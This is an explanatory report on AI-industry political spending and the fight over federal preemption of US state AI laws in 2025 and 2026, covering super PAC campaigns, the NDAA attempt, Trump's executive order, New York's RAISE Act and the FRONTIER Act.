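Bores' allies spent more AI money than his opponents did, whichever estimate is used. Sataua puts Public First's support at about $15 million. Everything-PR, a trade blog, found estimates for the network of $11 million, $13 million and more than $15 million. It also cites a Politico count of about $18 million for Anthropic-linked groups together with You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Adding the money spent against Bores brings the total to roughly the $27 million in the title of Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

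He lost anyway, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have kept the author of a strong state AI law out of Congress, but it had a weak claim to have won the argument. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he used his victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them.

It is also unclear whether the attack ads decided the race. A super PAC funded by backers of former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent about $10 million for Lasher, and outside spending from all sources came to more than $40 million, the most in any House primary of the cycle. Bores might have lost without any AI ads. The attack ads might also have helped him by making him famous as the candidate the AI industry feared.

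The race may still have worked as a warning. A state legislator considering a similar bill now knows that it could bring $8 million in attack ads, but also $15 million in support.

### The November results

Leading the Future had an easier time in other primaries, especially Republican ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). It then held back in the general election, spending only $7.4 million by October 26, compared with about $27 million on primaries, while its network still had $34 million in cash. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) attributed a change of tactics among the AI super PACs to a backlash from voters in both parties. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

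The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to WIRED figures reported in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That brought its spending on candidates for the whole cycle to about $37 million, little more than a quarter of the $140 million it had announced in April. All AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

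These were the main competitive races in which either network had spent money:

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | For Darline Graham (R), most of $4.8 million | | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st | For Aaron Flint (R), $590,000 | | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | For Laurie Buckhout (R), $509,000, in the primary | | Don Davis (D) |
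| Florida 25th | For Jared Moskowitz (D), $260,000 | For Scott Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | | For Rhett Marques (R), $960,000, in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th | | Against Gabe Evans (R), $600,000 | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | | For Pete Ricketts (R), $274,000 | Ricketts (R) |

The South Carolina figure needs care.

The $4.8 million combines the spending of American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Sataua took the higher figure from White's tracker, so the two figures probably differ in the date or the groups they cover. By either figure, this was the most the industry spent on a competitive general election race. Andrews made the money an issue, calling her opponent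 "Data Center Darline," and won by 51.1 percent to 46.7.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," though it got the result it wanted in only two of the four races, compared with one for Leading the Future. In the Florida race, the only one where the two networks backed opposing candidates, Public First spent over three times as much as Leading the Future, and its candidate lost.

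Party explains these results much better than AI money does. Democrats won all six races between a Democrat and a Republican, regardless of which candidate each network had backed. In Nebraska, the exception, Ricketts' main opponent was an independent. Democrats took both chambers of Congress that night, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). A Republican in a close race was likely to lose with or without help from an AI super PAC.

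Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, which is better evidence of a backlash. Those measures were about the data centers themselves, with no candidate or party label to influence the vote. The results make it plausible that Andrews' nickname for Graham hurt him, but they don't show how much.

Wins are just as hard to interpret. Ricketts kept his seat with $274,000 from Public First, but Fairshake had spent $13.5 million against his opponent, roughly 50 times as much. Nebraska is so Republican that even Fairshake's money may not have made the difference.

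A super PAC can also raise its success rate by backing favorites. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so a high overall win rate would be weak evidence that it can change results. Measuring that effect would require comparing equally close races that differed mainly in whether the super PAC spent money, which is difficult because super PACs do not choose their races at random.

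Leading the Future wants allies in the next Congress who will pass a national AI framework, and its spending on safe seats may have been meant to earn goodwill. A member who was certain to win can still be grateful for $300,000 in supportive advertising. If the spending worked this way, its effect would show up in votes on preemption rather than in election results.

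## The second attempt, November and December 2025, and what followed

Supporters of preemption made their second attempt through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. Oprysko's openly available work does not cover this attempt. The nearest substitute is Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025), which describes lobbyists from many industries trying to add measures to one of the few bills likely to pass by year's end. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called the bill "the last train leaving the station in 2025." AI policy was getting special attention.

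### The defense bill

Congress passes an NDAA every year, so members who dislike an addition must accept it or vote against the defense bill. The Byrd rule, which had forced Ted Cruz to rewrite the first moratorium as a condition on broadband money, doesn't apply to the NDAA. But the bill still takes the usual 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Republicans would need at least seven Democrats.

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that the House was "looking at" using the NDAA to pass preemption, according to Tech Policy Press. MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, that both chambers had already passed their own versions of the bill without preemption. Scalise would therefore have had to add it in the final negotiations. Members normally get one vote on the whole package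 after that, so it would have been much harder to remove the provision with a separate amendment, as the Senate had done in July.

President Trump endorsed the idea the next evening, calling for "one Federal Standard" that "protects children AND prevents censorship." In the summer, the public had only Cruz's word that Trump supported the moratorium. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* suggested that an explicit endorsement might bring Republican doubters into line. White House AI adviser David Sacks was leading the campaign with Scalise, and technology lobbyists were also pressing lawmakers. They particularly wanted to prevent regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

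A draft executive order against state AI laws, the fallback if legislation failed, leaked on November 19. Everett (2025), in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, reported that Trump might act alone if Congress dropped the preemption provision, and that congressional leaders would not let the AI dispute stop the defense bill from passing.

Scalise had still not published any text. Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) cited a Politico report that leaders were considering pairing preemption with rules on children's online safety. The pairing might have won votes, but without a text, supporters couldn't show a wavering senator which federal rules would replace the state ones, and opponents could assume that the provision was the summer's moratorium again.

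### Who stopped it

The 60-vote requirement meant that 41 of the 47 Democrats could block the defense bill, a power they had lacked in the summer. On November 20, Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren sent a letter urging their Democratic colleagues to commit to opposing the whole bill (Office of Sen. Ed Markey, 2025). Six days later, House members wrote to the leaders of both parties opposing both the NDAA provision and the draft order (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025).

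State officials organized much as they had in the spring. A bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the bill, citing scams, chatbots that encourage delusions and AI tools that engage children inappropriately, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Particle News reported 36 signers. A letter from state legislators had 280 signers from 43 states (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent), according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

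California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also wrote to congressional leaders, arguing that regulation and innovation could coexist and noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies (California Attorney General, 2025). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of those companies settled in California before it had any significant AI laws, but it does count against the idea that state regulation drives AI companies away.

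The alliance was unusually broad. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* lists child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders. All of them opposed blocking state laws without a strong federal alternative, so they didn't need to agree on what AI regulation should contain.

Republican support was also thin. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, told Politico that the idea had "lost its momentum" and lacked the votes, according to The Daily Signal. On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption. Brad Carson, who led Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded Public First, said the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back," according to MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates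 state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025).

### What supporters conceded

Scalise conceded only that he had chosen the wrong bill. He later told CNBC that state laws were "hurting innovation," and he still wanted to override them. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, made a more significant concession. Late in the fight, he endorsed a federal framework that, in Transformer's judgment, would have seemed too expansive to the industry six months earlier.

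Transformer concluded that preemption without a meaningful federal substitute was "dead in the water." The prediction has held up well, since the main proposals in Congress the following year included federal safety rules. The two defeats were probably not the only reason for including those rules. Any bill outside reconciliation would have needed Democratic votes, and few Democrats would have voted for preemption without getting something in return.

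Some opponents had also been open to a deal. In a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Carson said that if Washington found a "comprehensive federal approach," preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order." The two sides could now bargain over how strict the federal rules should be and how many state laws they should displace.

### The executive order of December 11

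The White House had revived its draft order by December 5, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). Trump signed the final version on December 11, with Cruz, Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick beside him. Axios reported the next morning that populist Republicans had tried at the last minute to shape the order and failed.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. The task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or that existing federal law preempted it, according to FGS Global (2025). The order also threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws. It assigned work to the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission as well (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration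 Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave alone state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. Mintz's *Federal Takeover of AI Governance* (2025) described the changes since the leaked draft as an attempt to remove some of the grounds for opposition. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, still criticized the order, as did Bonta.

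None of this voids a state law. An executive order directs federal officials, not state legislatures. Congress can override state law, and agencies can sometimes do so by regulation, but only with powers Congress has given them.

If the task force sued California over SB 53, the state's safety law for advanced AI models, the law would stay in force unless a judge blocked it. To win, the government would need to show that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Congress has passed no safety statute for such models, so the government would be left arguing that the law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a version of that argument from pork producers, who objected that most of the cost of a California animal welfare law fell on farmers in other states. Legal experts told Axios that the order's reading of the Constitution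 was flimsy and unlikely to succeed in court.

The funding threat has a similar weakness. Congress decides what federal money is for, and an agency can add conditions only where the law authorizing a grant allows it. Cruz had tried to write a condition on broadband funding into statute, and the Senate had refused.

But even a legally weak order can discourage legislators. In March 2026 Republicans in several conservative states wanted to pass AI safety bills but were afraid of angering the White House, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was still pending, so states could not know whether their bills would put them on it. In Utah, the White House pressed Republican state representative Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia stayed publicly defiant and won a race for the state Senate in June, according to Axios' *AI money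 finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). White House displeasure evidently did not end his career, but one race is weak evidence of how many other legislators quietly gave up.

### New York's RAISE Act

Companies that backed preemption kept lobbying the states. Sludge (2025) reported that just before Trump signed the order, OpenAI, Meta and the self-driving car company Waymo sent lobbyists to a gathering with Democratic governors, including Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan and Wes Moore of Maryland.

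New York's RAISE Act shows what a company could gain from this kind of work. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing an advanced model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Before signing the act in December, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to accept weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties, which brought the law closer to California's.

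The final law dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

Leading the Future then supported the law, while continuing to oppose Alex Bores, who had co-written the stronger version. Its affiliate Think Big had spent $118,350 against Bores in one week while the bill was pending, and Transformer reported shortly afterward that Hochul was considering changes. The timing doesn't establish that the ads influenced Hochul, because they were aimed at voters in a congressional primary and New York governors often negotiate amendments before signing a bill. Either way, the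 industry had obtained, without help from Congress, a law it could accept.

The same thing happened elsewhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills on advanced AI through June 2026, found that the strictest had failed while modest ones resembling the industry's own practice had become law. Fortune (2026) reported that six months after Trump's order, states were regulating AI more than before but had stepped back from their broadest proposals. The order may have contributed to that caution, but Hochul was negotiating her changes before Trump signed it.

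Colorado retreated further. A court blocked its AI Act, and legislators moved to replace it. The Justice Department intervened in the lawsuit against the act, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The White House wanted this sort of result from its litigation campaign, but it took a court to stop enforcement, and many in Colorado had their own reasons for wanting a narrower law. The foundation, which is sympathetic to preemption, still concluded that overriding state AI laws would require a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

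### The bargain in Congress

The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. Only Congress could put it into effect, and lobbyists who had spent a year courting the administration turned to lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026).

The first serious bipartisan text came in June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have turned the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into national ones. In return, it would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The block would have expired after three years to force Congress to return to the subject, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible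 Innovation had run ads against Trahan's plan in her district before the draft came out, as MacKenzie announced in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper (2026) reported, and 203 state legislators also opposed it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

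Obernolte and Trahan made both kinds of changes. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes in detail.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State rules it would block | Those that specifically regulate AI model development | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting |
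| Who must hire a licensed outside verifier | Every large developer of frontier models | Only the very largest |
| When preemption ends | After three years | No end date in the summary |

The June draft would have blocked a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The July bill probably would not, because such summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The narrower scope persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, to support the bill, according to Trahan's office.

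The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying the order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and ordinary reporting violations could cost $1 million a day. The House moratorium of May 2025 would have stopped state enforcement for ten years and required nothing of AI companies in return. The FRONTIER Act, the leading bipartisan bill fourteen months later, offered them much less relief from state law and included the federal suspension power.

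The FRONTIER Act hasn't passed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, then led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately. On November 19, Beyer joined Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in releasing an outline for a separate AI safety bill, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

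The FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced unless it passes by early January, when the current Congress ends and Democrats take control of both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to remain but think a federal standard could follow. Democrats couldn't enact one alone, because it would need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

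State laws will keep taking effect. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires developers to publish risk assessments, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Center Forward (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. So does Illinois' SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, says no president or agency can erase such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

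For the largest developers, these three laws overlap more than they conflict. California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a company that reports to both within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The audits add to companies' costs, but a company can comply with Illinois law without breaking the law in California or New York. The industry still has a strong reason to want preemption, because the strictest state in effect sets the standard for the whole country.
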